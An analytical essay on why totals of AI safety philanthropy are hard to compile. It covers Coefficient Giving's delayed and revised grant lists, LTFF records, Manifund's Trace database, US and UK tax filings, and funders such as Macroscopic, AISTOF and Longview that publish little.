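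Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety. By default, it and Good Ventures donate the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither has a financial interest in companies affected by the policies they support. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects its investments in AI safety and biosecurity companies to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. A compiler who looks only at the donated shares, whose value is uncertain, would file the whole transaction under global health and miss the cash that the company received for AI safety work.

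## Grant databases and payout reports

Most funding totals start from lists that the funders publish, so any gap in a list becomes a gap in the total. The most important lists are Coefficient Giving's. A compiler who uses them can get the total wrong because some grants never appear, others appear months late, and Coefficient sometimes changes a grant's date or category. Its labels also don't always match what the compiler means by AI safety.

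### From approval to publication

*Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* describes what happened after Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, approved a grant. Staff first decided whether to publish it. If they chose to, the communications team drafted a description and the grant's investigator checked it, sometimes with the recipient. Publication could then wait for a backlog to clear, or for the recipient to finish a press release or website.

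Open Philanthropy published almost all its grants. It kept some private because the recipient asked, or because publicity could put people in danger or help political opponents. AI policy has organised opponents, so grants for it are probably more likely to be missing than grants for research. From 2023, most entries for individuals gave the amount and the subject but no name. Leaving out names doesn't change a total, but it makes it harder to notice when two funders have listed the same grant.

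The current process is similar. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund now lists "the vast majority" of its grants separately, and entries typically appear within a few months. In mid-2025 Coefficient stopped writing a summary page for most grants, so compilers have less information for classifying recent ones. Some entries combine several similar grants, so counting entries understates the number of grants.

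The lists may also leave out money from other donors. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2025), warned that its grants database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work. Berger said the database generally omitted grants that donors other than Good Ventures made on Open Philanthropy's advice, because Open Philanthropy didn't want to take undue credit for them. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes.

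Other donors' share has since grown. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient directed more than $200m from other donors in 2025, about a fifth of the total of over $1bn reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient's description of its newer lists gives no rule for counting this money. If the old rule still applies, and AI receives the same share of other donors' money as of the total, about a fifth of Coefficient's AI grants for 2025 would be missing from the lists.

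### Missing and late grants

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals for its work on technical AI safety, security and field-building, which includes training people and starting organisations. Readers can compare these totals with Coefficient Giving's public lists for its main AI fund and for GCR Opportunities, its fund for global catastrophic risks.

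| Year | Coefficient's own statement | Public lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | $63.6m, as McAleese counted it in January 2025 |
| 2025 | $351m | $324.3m for the main AI fund, $85.0m for GCR Opportunities |
| 2026 | $352m in August alone, over $1bn expected for the year | $240.6m and $46.3m so far |

For 2025, the statement's total of $351m exceeds the main AI fund's list by $26.7m, but this doesn't show how much is missing from the lists. The statement doesn't mention policy work as part of the $351m, while the main AI fund's list probably includes some. Some field-building grants may also be on the GCR Opportunities list. If $60m of the main list is for policy, only $264.3m of that list counts toward the $351m, and the other $86.7m must be elsewhere. That is slightly more than the whole GCR Opportunities list, so at least some grants would be missing from both lists. If the main list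 has no policy grants, the GCR Opportunities list could easily account for the whole $26.7m difference.

The gap is much clearer in the 2026 figures. In Manifund's November bulletin, the two lists contained 88 grants worth $286.9m. Even if Coefficient had made all of them in August, at least $65m of that month's commitments would still be missing. The real gap must be much larger, because Coefficient also made grants in other months.

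Manifund identified three of the missing grants: $160m for Resolution, more than $70m for Redwood Research, and $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they are worth about as much as all 75 grants on the main AI fund's list for 2026. Coefficient approved the $10m grant 12 days after its first conversation about the project, which is less time than a grant typically takes to appear in the database.

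A fixed reporting delay leaves more money out of a grant list as giving grows. If giving is even through the year, a three-month delay leaves out $42m when the annual total is $168m, and $250m when it is $1bn. A list for the current year can therefore look flat while the funder's giving is rising quickly.

Compilers can fill some gaps from recipients' own lists, but the amounts may not match the funder's. Coefficient Giving reports a $68m renewal for Epoch AI over three years. Epoch's list shows $22.7m for October 2026, a third of that amount, so it probably records only the first year's instalment. A compiler who used Epoch's figure would be adding it to a total that counts Coefficient's other multi-year grants in full.

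### Changes of date, category and amount

The total for a finished year can also change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities figure for 2025 fell 12%, from $97.0m to $85.0m. Manifund concluded that Coefficient changes the dates or categories of existing grants as well as adding new ones.

If Coefficient changes how it lists a $12m grant, the effect on a total depends on what it changes. If it changes the year from 2025 to 2026, the 2025 total falls and the 2026 total rises, but the cumulative total stays the same. If it moves the grant to the main AI fund, the total rises by $12m for a compiler who counts only that fund, but stays the same for one who counts both funds. If it moves the grant to biosecurity, the AI total falls by $12m. A compiler can tell these cases apart only by saving dated copies of the lists and comparing them grant by grant.

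Amounts can also change. In July 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended £245,895 for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which trains engineers for technical safety work. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the entry, with a conversion to about $318,272 and a note that the amount changed the following month.

Open Philanthropy filed that grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", although its purpose was to train people for AI alignment. It gave the same label to *AI Safety Support* (2024), a single entry that covers two grants worth $2.38m for the training programme MATS. Anyone who searched the database by its AI category, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", would have missed both programmes.

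### Explaining the $63.6m for 2024

McAleese's $63.6m is $104.4m less than Coefficient's $168m. McAleese does not break down the Open Philanthropy figure by programme, so explaining the difference requires other evidence.

Berger put the year's commitments to technical AI safety research at roughly $50m of the $168m, which leaves about $118m for security and field-building. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) used the database's AI category and found $28m for technical work so far that year. If McAleese counted at least that much, technical research explains no more than about $22m of the difference. The rest, at least about $82m, must be security and field-building grants that McAleese either left out or couldn't see.

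A rough split between those two causes needs two assumptions. The first is that other donors supplied 15% of the $168m, the same share as across all cause areas, and that none of their grants were in the database. The second is that the remaining grants were spread evenly over the year and took three months to appear in the database.

| Cause | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Other donors' grants | 15% of $168m | $25.2m |
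| Grants not yet published | A quarter of the remaining $142.8m | $35.7m |
| Published grants that McAleese didn't count | $107.1m − $63.6m | $43.5m |
| **Total difference** | | **$104.4m** |

On these assumptions, missing grants explain nearly three fifths of the difference and scope explains the rest. The same assumptions imply that about $32m of the $50m of technical research was in the database by January, which fits reasonably well with the $28m found in October. But the split is only illustrative. If no grants were missing, scope would explain the whole difference. Scope would also matter more if McAleese's figure includes policy grants, which are probably not part of the $168m. If $20m of the $63.6m was for policy, McAleese didn't count $63.5m of the published grants that belong to the $168m.

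Delay also affected the trend in the October count. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* projected $10.8m for the whole of 2024, excluding evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), which was 83% below the $62.1m it found for 2022. Berger's later figures put benchmarks for AI agents at about $25m of the $50m. That leaves about $25m for other technical research, which would make the fall about 60%. The comparison is rough because the October count also included some field-building, but the cut was probably much smaller than it appeared from the database at the time.

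Mixing sources can distort growth estimates even more. Comparing McAleese's $63.6m for 2024 with Manifund's $409m for 2025 makes Coefficient's AI giving appear to have grown more than sixfold. By Coefficient's own figures, it roughly doubled, from $168m to $351m. Replacing McAleese's figure with the $168m would raise the private total for 2024 from $88.3m to about $193m, though the total would then cover a wider range of work.

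### Two sets of figures for the LTFF

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used to publish payout reports in which its managers explained why they had made their grants. *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains why EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, replaced these reports with a database. The reports came out slowly and took time that managers could have spent evaluating applications. The database lists the fund, recipient, amount and a summary of the project, and EA Funds expected to add most entries soon after payment.

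The LTFF's last narrative report covers May 2023 to March 2024, so anyone compiling yearly totals has to sort its grants by date first. For later grants, the only sources are the database and a second set of figures, which Manifund found in the data behind a payout chart on EA Funds' website.

| Period | Grants database | Payout chart |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 700 grants, $30.6m | 823 grants, $35.5m |
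| 2025 | 20 grants, $1.16m | 20 grants, $1.16m |
| 2026, as of 1 November | 13 grants, $0.69m | 18 grants, $1.52m |

The database omits 15% of the grants on the chart and 14% of the money. Some of these omissions may be deliberate, because EA Funds set up the database for only its public grants.

For 2026, the chart shows five more grants than the database, and $0.83m more in total. If the other 13 grants are the same in both, the five extra grants average $166,000, which is more than the fund usually gave. Some of the changes in the database are due to delays in adding grants. Its 2026 total was only $0.3m in mid-October, before EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter.

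These amounts hardly affect the field's total, but they make a large difference to the LTFF's figures for its last year. The database shows a 40% fall from 2025, while the chart shows a 31% rise. The chart is probably more accurate, since the database still had no grants from after June. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, but none of its grants were public by 1 November.

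### Scaling up an unfinished year

Some compilers correct for late entries by estimating the rest of the year. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) did this for effective altruism as a whole. It combined the grant lists of EA Funds, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. It also added summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators, removed duplicates and adjusted for inflation. GiveWell's list for 2025 looked complete up to the end of June, so the compilation dropped any later grants and doubled the first-half total.

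The results suggested that funding had fallen steadily since 2022 and that global health was losing money to AI and other long-term causes. The author already suspected that the drop in GiveWell's grants was wrong. A commenter then pointed to GiveWell's forecast of $350m for the year, $155m more than the estimate. The estimate, made by doubling the first-half total, must therefore have been about $195m, so the list showed about $97.5m for the first half. To reach its forecast, GiveWell would have had to make about 72% of its grants by value in the second half.

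Coefficient's 2026 giving is even harder to estimate from part of the year. Suppose it commits exactly $1bn, with $352m in August and the rest spread evenly over the other eleven months. Scaling up the January–July total to a full year would give $707m, while including August would give $1.15bn.

Other commenters found more gaps. One reported that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Another cited a memo by Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers, who included Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, Macroscopic and many smaller funders. They found that total funding had risen between 2023 and 2024. A third objected that most of the money for charities in the movement may come from donors who don't identify with it, and suggested starting the count from the charities instead.

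The author responded by raising the GiveWell estimate, adding Longview and Founders Pledge, and using higher Open Philanthropy figures to allow for unpublished grants. The author then withdrew some of the original observations and wrote that the new data contradicted the overall decline. A quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants also suggested that funding for AI had increased while funding for other long-term causes had stayed about the same.

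The revised Open Philanthropy figures covered only 2024 and 2025, and the author warned that they were "really not comparable with earlier years". Suppose a funder gives $100m every year but publishes only $80m of it. If a compiler corrects only the latest year, the funder's giving appears to rise by 25%.

The post now directs readers to *EA Grants Database*, a website launched in February 2026. A script updates the site from data that major funders publish, which makes it easy to keep current. However, the script can't add grants that the funders haven't disclosed.

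### Trace and the lists it draws on

Manifund launched Trace in August 2026 to provide a more complete record of AI safety funding. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database covered $2.8bn, with over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders. By November it had grown to $3.5bn and over 4,900 grants. The added grants averaged roughly $1.75m each, nearly three times the average at launch, so much of the increase probably came from a few large entries. Some of the new entries may be old grants that Manifund had only just found, so the increase doesn't measure how much donors gave in those months.

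By late August, Manifund was using 23 kinds of source, including funders' grant lists, tax returns, recipients' announcements, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website, and the Donations List Website, an earlier database by Vipul Naik. Manifund calls Naik's site a "spiritual predecessor" and, at his request, warns that its data are preliminary and not fully checked. Any errors in the records Manifund took from the site could now be in Trace too.

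AI does most of Trace's sorting by cause, and Manifund warns that the tags may be inaccurate. A wrong tag on a grant the size of Resolution's would change the total by almost 5%, though an error on a small grant hardly matters. Trace also includes Manifund's guesses, such as a lump sum for most of what the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives. Manifund marks these as estimates, so users can remove them to see how much they add to a total.

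Duplicates are harder to rule out. Trace uses both the Future of Life Institute's grant list and its tax returns, and both SFF's recommendations and Tallinn's own list of donations, so the same grant could appear in both sources of a pair. Trace's documentation gives no rule for matching records or for subtracting money that one funder gives to another. Trace's code is public, and anyone can download the data and check known cases, such as whether the AI safety total includes both Open Philanthropy's $3.1m gift to the LTFF in 2023 and the LTFF's own grants in full.

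*Announcing Trace* also names five similar lists, including Longterm Wiki and the EA Grants Database. These lists often copy the same funders' data, so a grant that Coefficient hasn't published can be missing from all of them. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a figure is complete. A record that the funder is legally required to file, such as a tax return, is a better check.

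## What tax filings show and omit

Charities and foundations in the United States file a return each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and most of each return is public. Unlike a grants database, a return must include all the money the filer gave away. But a grant can take nearly two years to appear, and the return often omits the donor's identity or the grant's purpose.

### What each form discloses

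A public charity, which raises money from many sources, files Form 990. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person or family, files Form 990-PF. Several schedules go with these forms.

| Form or schedule | Who files it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | Public charities and most other tax-exempt groups | Revenue, spending, assets and debts |
| Schedule I | Form 990 filers that make grants in the US | Grants to domestic organisations and governments, and totals for individuals |
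| Schedule F | Form 990 filers active abroad | Grants to foreign recipients |
| Schedule B | Filers with large donors | Donors' names, but only for private foundations and political organisations |
| Form 990-PF | Private foundations | Each grant paid, and each grant approved for future payment |

Form 990 provides the totals needed for a bottom-up sum. The New Venture Fund (2025), a large charity that hosts other people's projects, reported spending $723.0m in 2024, $60.7m more than its revenue. Its net assets fell by $93.0m, so the other $32.3m of the fall came from something else, such as a change in the value of investments. Anyone using the fall in net assets to work out the year's donations would have to allow for that $32.3m.

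Very small groups disclose less. Groups with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can file a shorter form, according to *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page in ProPublica's database of tax returns. Those that take in less than $50,000 send only an electronic postcard to confirm that they still exist.

A charity must list its domestic grants on Schedule I once its grants to US organisations and governments exceed $5,000 in total, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024). Grants to individuals appear as totals for each type of help, without names, so a regranter's hundred research stipends might take up a single line.

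Filers report their large donors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more, on Schedule B. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), private foundations' schedules are open to the public, but ordinary charities don't have to publicly reveal donors' names and addresses. The amounts can still be visible. If an AI safety charity's schedule shows an anonymous gift of $5,160,000 and a foundation's return shows a payment of the same amount to that charity, the compiler has probably found the donor.

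Form 990-PF is the most useful return for a top-down tally. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists $320.9m of grants paid and $134.7m approved for future payment. The grants paid include $1.53m to the Center for a New American Security for AI policy, and the grants approved for future payment include another $3.28m for the same work. Once the foundation pays that $3.28m, a later return will list it under grants paid, so a compiler who adds both lists every year will count it twice.

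The return also gives two figures for the year's grants. The $320.9m is cash paid, while the $369.4m in the foundation's books includes some grants it had promised but not yet paid. ProPublica's summary gives a third figure, $337.7m of "charitable disbursements", which includes $16.7m of running costs.

Schedule B lists two contributors to the foundation. Dustin Moskovitz gave $1.91bn, nearly all of it in shares, and the Future of Life Institute gave $161,864. Neither gift counts as funding for AI safety, because the money had only reached another funder. The foundation also got back $2.2m of grants it had made in earlier years, which a careful compiler would subtract from those years' totals.

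### Finding the AI grants

Form 990-PF has a column for the purpose of each grant, but the entries are short. In the Good Ventures return, payments whose purpose or recipient refers to AI, alignment or language models total about $35m. About $1.7m of this went to 25 individuals in a fellowship programme for AI researchers. The return lists them all by name, unlike Open Philanthropy's own database.

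Five other recipients do at least some work that could count as AI safety, but their entries don't mention AI.

| Recipient | Stated purpose | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, a think tank | General support | $26.67m |
| Georgetown University | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $17.89m |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | General support | $11.84m |
| Redwood Research | A co-working space | $3.00m |
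| National Science Foundation (NSF) | General support | $2.50m |
| **Total** | | **$61.89m** |

Adding them all would raise the AI total from about $35m to $97m. RAND accounts for over two fifths of the difference. It works on subjects from defence to education, so a compiler has to look up its grants elsewhere. McAleese's estimate of about $46m for Open Philanthropy in 2023 falls within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

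Similar names can also mislead. The return lists $1.25m for the Alignment Research Center, often called ARC, and $3m for "ARC Research Institute", which appears to be the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organization.

Repeated lines on a tax return can be separate payments. Two payments of $204,119 to the Federation of American Scientists have identical descriptions, and so do two of $110,264 to Stanford. Deleting every repeated line might therefore remove real payments from the total. It is safer to add up all the lines and compare the sum with the total printed on the return.

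### When a grant of January 2025 becomes visible

Form 990 is due on the fifteenth day of the fifth month after the filer's year ends, according to *Fill out Schedule I (Form 990) Online in 2026*, a guide from the document-software company PDF Guru. Form 990-PF has the same deadline, and filers of either form can get a six-month extension, which large filers often use. The New Venture Fund submitted its return for 2024 on 11 November 2025, and an officer of Good Ventures signed its return for the year to June 2023 on 15 May 2024, the last day allowed.

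For a grant that a donor pays in January 2025, the date depends on the donor's accounting year:

| Donor's year ends | Year that includes the grant | Normal deadline | Deadline with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | July 2024 to June 2025 | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| December | January to December 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |

The grant could therefore stay out of public view for 16 months if Good Ventures made it, or 22 months if it came from a foundation whose tax year is the calendar year. The wait can be longer because the IRS has to process the return before databases can copy it.

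Grants paid on consecutive days can fall in different accounting years and so appear in different tax filings. If Good Ventures paid one grant on 30 June 2025 and another on 1 July, the extended filing deadlines would be May 2026 for the first and May 2027 for the second.

### Fitting accounting years to calendar years

Good Ventures' reporting year ends in June, but most published totals use calendar years, so a compiler has to combine two returns to cover one year. The usual approximation adds half of each. The foundation's charitable disbursements were $168.4m in the year to June 2021 and $343.6m in the year to June 2022, which gives $256.0m for calendar 2021. This assumes that payments were spread evenly through each year, and a few large grants can easily make that assumption wrong.

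The same tax return can also be listed under different years. The IRS calls the return for July 2022 to June 2023 a 2022 return, while ProPublica puts it under 2023. The foundation's giving therefore doubled between 2020 and 2021 by the IRS's labels, but between 2021 and 2022 by ProPublica's. A compiler who took one foundation's figures from the forms and another's from ProPublica could be adding different years together.

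### Where the trail breaks

Only the organization that legally makes a grant lists it in its tax return. Several organizations may pay the grants that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) recommends, so no single return covers them all. The Good Ventures Foundation's return, for example, lists the grants the foundation pays but omits those paid by a donor-advised fund or one of Coefficient's own entities.

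The sponsor of a donor-advised fund lists its grants to charities on its tax return, but not which client recommended each grant. National Philanthropic Trust, one of the largest sponsors, made $5.6bn of grants in the year to June 2024, according to its *Consolidated Statements of Activities* (2024). McAleese counted $88.3m of private AI safety funding in total for 2024, less than 2% of that sum, so even a big AI safety donor among the trust's clients would be hard to spot.

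Private foundations must state whether they paid into a donor-advised fund that they or their insiders advise. Good Ventures answered no for the year ending June 2023. If Moskovitz and Tuna used such a fund that year, the money must have come from outside the foundation or already been in the account.

Good Ventures' funders have given through a separate body before. Impala, a data company, lists "Good Ventures c/o Silicon Valley Community Foundation", which paid $99.3m to four recipients in 2018 and then closed. The main foundation's return for the year to June 2018 shows charitable disbursements of only $39.3m. Anyone who relied on that return alone would have missed most of the giving under the Good Ventures name.

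**Fiscal sponsors.** Good Ventures gave $1.96m for the work of Epoch, a research group, but its filing lists the recipient as Rethink Priorities, Epoch's fiscal sponsor at the time. Epoch appears only in the purpose column, so a search of recipients would miss it. Lightcone's $500,000 is likewise listed under the Center for Applied Rationality. Sponsors' own returns combine these projects with their other activities, so a compiler can't determine Epoch's spending for that year from Rethink Priorities' totals.

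Rethink Priorities also received $690,000 from the foundation for "project consulting". The grant list omits this payment because it was a fee rather than a grant. Rethink Priorities would probably report it on its own return as earned income rather than a donation.

One charity can appear under two names in the same return. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report* (2024) states that its American affiliate, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, was formerly the Centre for Effective Altruism USA. The Good Ventures return lists both, with $4.9m under the new name and $13.6m under the old one. A table sorted by recipient would show the organisation's $18.5m as two separate entries.

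The same return lists four payments, totaling $5.87m, for the "EA Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund" together. A compiler who wants to subtract gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund can confirm that the payments were made but can't tell how much of the money that fund received.

Groups under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code can lobby without the limit that applies to 501(c)(3) charities, which makes this status attractive for advocacy on AI policy. They file Form 990 and list their grants, but Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) describes a rule change that let them stop giving donors' names to the IRS. The IRS still has a private record of large donors to charities.

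Good Ventures reports one related group of this kind, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is under common control with it. The foundation reports no transfers to such groups during the year, so any grants the Action Fund made must have come from other money. A compiler would have to look for those grants in the Action Fund's own return.

A rich donor can also give through a limited liability company, which files no public return. If the company gives $5m to an AI safety charity, the charity's revenue rises by $5m, but no public filing identifies the donor or the gift. Subtracting the known grants from the charity's total donations would show that some money came from elsewhere, but not who gave it.

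A public charity reports foreign grants on Schedule F, not Schedule I (*Tax Brief*, from the accounting firm Jones & Roth, 2024), so a compiler who reads only Schedule I will miss them. Schedule F usually gives the region but not the recipient's name, so a gift to a British research group may appear only as a grant to Europe. Private foundations do name foreign recipients. The Good Ventures return, for example, lists three payments totaling $1.32m to AI Safety Support in Sydney.

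### Reconciling Good Ventures' figures for 2023

Good Ventures reports that in 2023 it funded $575m of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended and about $4m of other grants. The foundation's tax returns suggest a much lower figure.

| Figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures' own statement for 2023 | $579m |
| Charitable disbursements, July 2022 to June 2023 | $337.7m |
| Charitable disbursements, July 2023 to June 2024 | $377.4m |
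| Half of each, as an estimate for calendar 2023 | $357.5m |
| **Gap** | **$221m** |

Uneven timing alone is an unlikely explanation. The foundation disbursed $715m over the two years, so it would have had to pay 81% of that in the middle twelve months to reach $579m in calendar 2023.

Multi-year grants could also create a gap if the statement counts them in full and the returns count only the payments. But the foundation's books include unconditional promises, and its total expenses on that basis were $423.4m and $377.2m. Half of each adds up to $400.3m, which is $179m short of the statement even though those expenses include taxes and other costs. Conditional grants not yet in the books could account for some of that shortfall.

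A better explanation is that another entity paid some of the grants. The $575m includes $155m for charities that GiveWell recommends, but the foundation's list of payments up to June 2023 shows none to the Against Malaria Foundation or New Incentives, two of GiveWell's top charities at the time. If another entity paid the whole $155m, the gap falls to about $66m, which timing and conditional grants could plausibly explain. Checking the following year's return would test this, since the foundation could have paid GiveWell's charities in the second half of 2023.

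A tax return can omit a large share of a funder's total grants without omitting a large share of its AI safety grants. Scaling up the AI payments in the return by the ratio of $579m to $357.5m would increase them by 62%, even though most of the missing money may have gone to malaria nets and vaccinations.

Reconciling the figures from the recipient's side raises the same problem with dates. Good Ventures made two general-support payments to the Center for AI Safety in the year to June 2023, of $5.16m and $4.03m, but its return doesn't give the date of either. If the center uses calendar years and records each grant when the money arrives, its Form 990 for 2022 could include neither payment, either one, or both ($9.19m). Combining 2022 and 2023 before comparing the donations on the center's returns with its donors' lists removes most of that uncertainty. Whatever remains is likely to come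 from donors who publish nothing, or from grants that the center recorded in full before the money arrived.

### Britain and Switzerland

Charities in England and Wales have ten months after their financial year ends to file accounts with the Charity Commission, the regulator. In a report filed with the accounts, the trustees explain what the charity did and which other bodies it works with. They normally name the institutions that received large grants but needn't name most donors. American returns contain much less of this explanation.

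Tax filings can help a compiler find double counting. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) states that it has sometimes given grants to two affiliated research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. Good Ventures' return shows $2.51m for the Global Priorities Institute through Effective Ventures and $2.38m through the University of Oxford. If Effective Ventures passed the $2.51m to the university, adding both organisations' income would count it twice.

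Swiss foundations send their annual accounts to a public supervisor, but most have no duty to publish them or to list their grants. The commercial register shows a foundation's purpose and board members, which doesn't help estimate its annual giving. Macroscopic, for example, has a grants page that Manifund uses as a source for its Trace database, but outsiders can't tell whether the page is complete because there are no public accounts to compare it with.

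### Checking finished years

Filings are most useful for checking a year that ended some time ago. They can reveal a funder that a tally left out, or show that a donor paid a grant it had announced, and when. For example, Open Philanthropy's $5m for the NSF's AI safety programme created a possible overlap in McAleese's table for 2024. The Good Ventures return shows that the foundation had paid $2.5m by June 2023 and approved another $2.5m for later, so the overlap in a 2024 total based on payments can't exceed $2.5m.

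Anyone adding up grants for the current year has to rely on funders' own lists and announcements. Good Ventures' grants from the first half of 2026 may not appear in a tax return until May 2027, and those from the second half may not appear until May 2028.

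## Donors who do not publish their giving

Some large donors do not appear in public grant lists or the public parts of tax returns. They give anonymously, run funds that publish no complete list of grants, or pay grants privately on an adviser's recommendation. In Manifund's table for 2025, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) account for $105m of the $566m, but the evidence for all three figures is thin. The Astralis Foundation has no 2025 figure.

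### Anonymous gifts

An anonymous gift can be easy to count, because the recipient may publish its details without naming the donor. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes a gift of 3,001 MKR, a cryptocurrency token, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The donor, a cryptocurrency investor, had also given $1.01m in 2017. MIRI could spend up to $2.5m of the new gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.59m from 2025.

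The gift probably still shows in MIRI's accounts. If MIRI spent the maximum each year, it had $8.09m of the gift left at the end of 2023 and $5.59m a year later. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists donor-restricted assets of $9.01m and $6.25m on those dates, so the gift would account for about nine tenths of them. MIRI's new grants, contracts and contributions in 2024 were $0.6m. A compiler who counts income would record very little for MIRI that year, although MIRI could spend $2.5m of the 2021 gift.

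The donor's name matters mainly for finding duplicates. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10m from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9m from an anonymous donor. A compiler can search other lists for Moskovitz's $10m and remove any duplicate. The anonymous donor might be one of Longview's clients, in which case Longview's total may already include the $2.9m, but an outsider can't check.

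MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8m from about 350 donors. MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one person, so the true number of donors is higher, but the $1.8m includes the anonymous gifts. MIRI names 18 of the roughly 50 people who gave about $5,000 or more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added $1.6m in matching funds, which SFF's own total may also include.

Anonymous donors can also drop out of the record. The Lightcone Commons launch post mentioned two anonymous donors, but by November 2026 the website no longer mentioned them, so anyone compiling a total from the website alone would miss at least $5m.

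### Funders without a full grant list

Manifund's figure of $30m for Macroscopic comes from one sentence on the EA Forum wiki page *Macroscopic Ventures*, which puts the foundation's 2025 grants at "around $30 million". That figure covers all of Macroscopic's grants, and the foundation also funds animal welfare. If a fifth of the money went to other causes, the AI figure would be $24m.

The $100m that Manifund expects from Macroscopic in 2026 may also include investments. Impactpool's job-board profile, *Macroscopic Ventures*, gives up to $100m a year as the limit for grants and investments together, while Macroscopic's own grants page describes the same sum as money it plans to "give". Investments could be a large part of it, since Macroscopic has bought shares in companies before, including Anthropic. Anyone who counts the full $100m as donations to AI safety is assuming that Macroscopic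 will reach its limit, make no investments and spend everything on AI safety.

Some of Macroscopic's older commitments are public. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, titled with Macroscopic's former name, lists $15m for the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3m for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, both from 2021. These figures are useful for a cumulative total, but they don't show how much Macroscopic paid in any one year.

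AISTOF publishes even less. Manifund's Trace database estimates that AISTOF gave $15m in 2025 and has given $47m since it started in 2023. Only 9% of the $47m, or about $4.2m, consists of itemised grants, and the other $43m is a guess. AISTOF's grants through Manifund's platform in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026 add up to $4.5m, so nearly all the itemised money probably went through that platform.

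AISTOF says it has raised more than $30m and made more than 150 grants. If it has given $47m, it must have raised at least $17m more than that minimum. Manifund also has two figures for 2026, $25m in Trace and $40m in its table of funders, which it bases on private communications.

Manifund defends such estimates in *Announcing Trace*, saying that guesses are "more helpful than nothing". That is right for a field total, because leaving AISTOF out would count its giving as zero, which is certainly wrong. But the estimates are a poor basis for measuring growth, because a rise from $15m to $25m could come from a change in Manifund's assumptions.

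Astralis publishes no totals on its website. Its figures come from an August 2026 job posting that survives on another organisation's job board. According to the posting, Astralis raised and deployed over $30m in its first 18 months, planned to "mobilize" about $100m in 2026, and hoped to grant $100m in 2027. The 2026 figure may refer mostly to fundraising, because if Astralis had expected to grant that much in 2026, its goal for 2027 would mean no growth.

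Spread evenly over 18 months, the $30m in the posting is $20m a year. If Astralis was operating throughout 2025, Manifund's $566m could be about $20m too low.

A funder may also name its recipients without publishing the amounts. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave more than $10m to 27 AI safety projects announced in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. It has since listed another 21 projects without publishing a total. At the same average, their funding would come to about $7.8m, but the new projects may be larger or smaller.

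### Longview and its clients

Longview's clients often pay their grants themselves, so its own records show only part of the money. In *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, Kindora's profile of Longview's American charity, the largest grant listed for 2025 is $219,000. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that raised $20m and paid $11.1m to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview offers the fund's disbursement report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000.

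Longview's total for 2025 depends on where the compiler looks:

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* | Over $50m | Longview's funds and advisory work |
| A staff member's post, cited by Manifund | Over $60m | Entered by Manifund as AI safety |
| A job posting from August 2026 | Over $75m | All causes |

All three figures could be true, since each is a minimum and the $50m figure may have been written before the year ended. But the $60m may be an earlier count of Longview's giving to all causes, with AI receiving only part of it, so it would be risky to conclude that AI received $60m of the $75m.

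The first forecast for 2026, $350m in the first edition of Manifund's bulletin, was much further off. Manifund based it on a running total on Longview's website, which rose by $177m, from $89m at the end of 2025 to $266m in June 2026. Manifund doubled that rise to cover the whole year and rounded the result. In the same edition, Manifund wrote that Longview "already has tripled" its giving, presumably because $177m is about three times $60m.

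This calculation assumes that Longview would direct as much money in the second half of the year as in the first, and that all the money added to the running total between January and June was given in those months. Longview's other figures make the second assumption doubtful. According to the staff member's post, the $60m for 2025 was more than twice the figure for 2024. If 2024 was a little under $30m, those two years add up to almost $90m, which leaves almost none of the $89m total for 2018 to 2023. That total was therefore probably incomplete or covered only some of Longview's work, and part of the jump to $266m may have been older grants.

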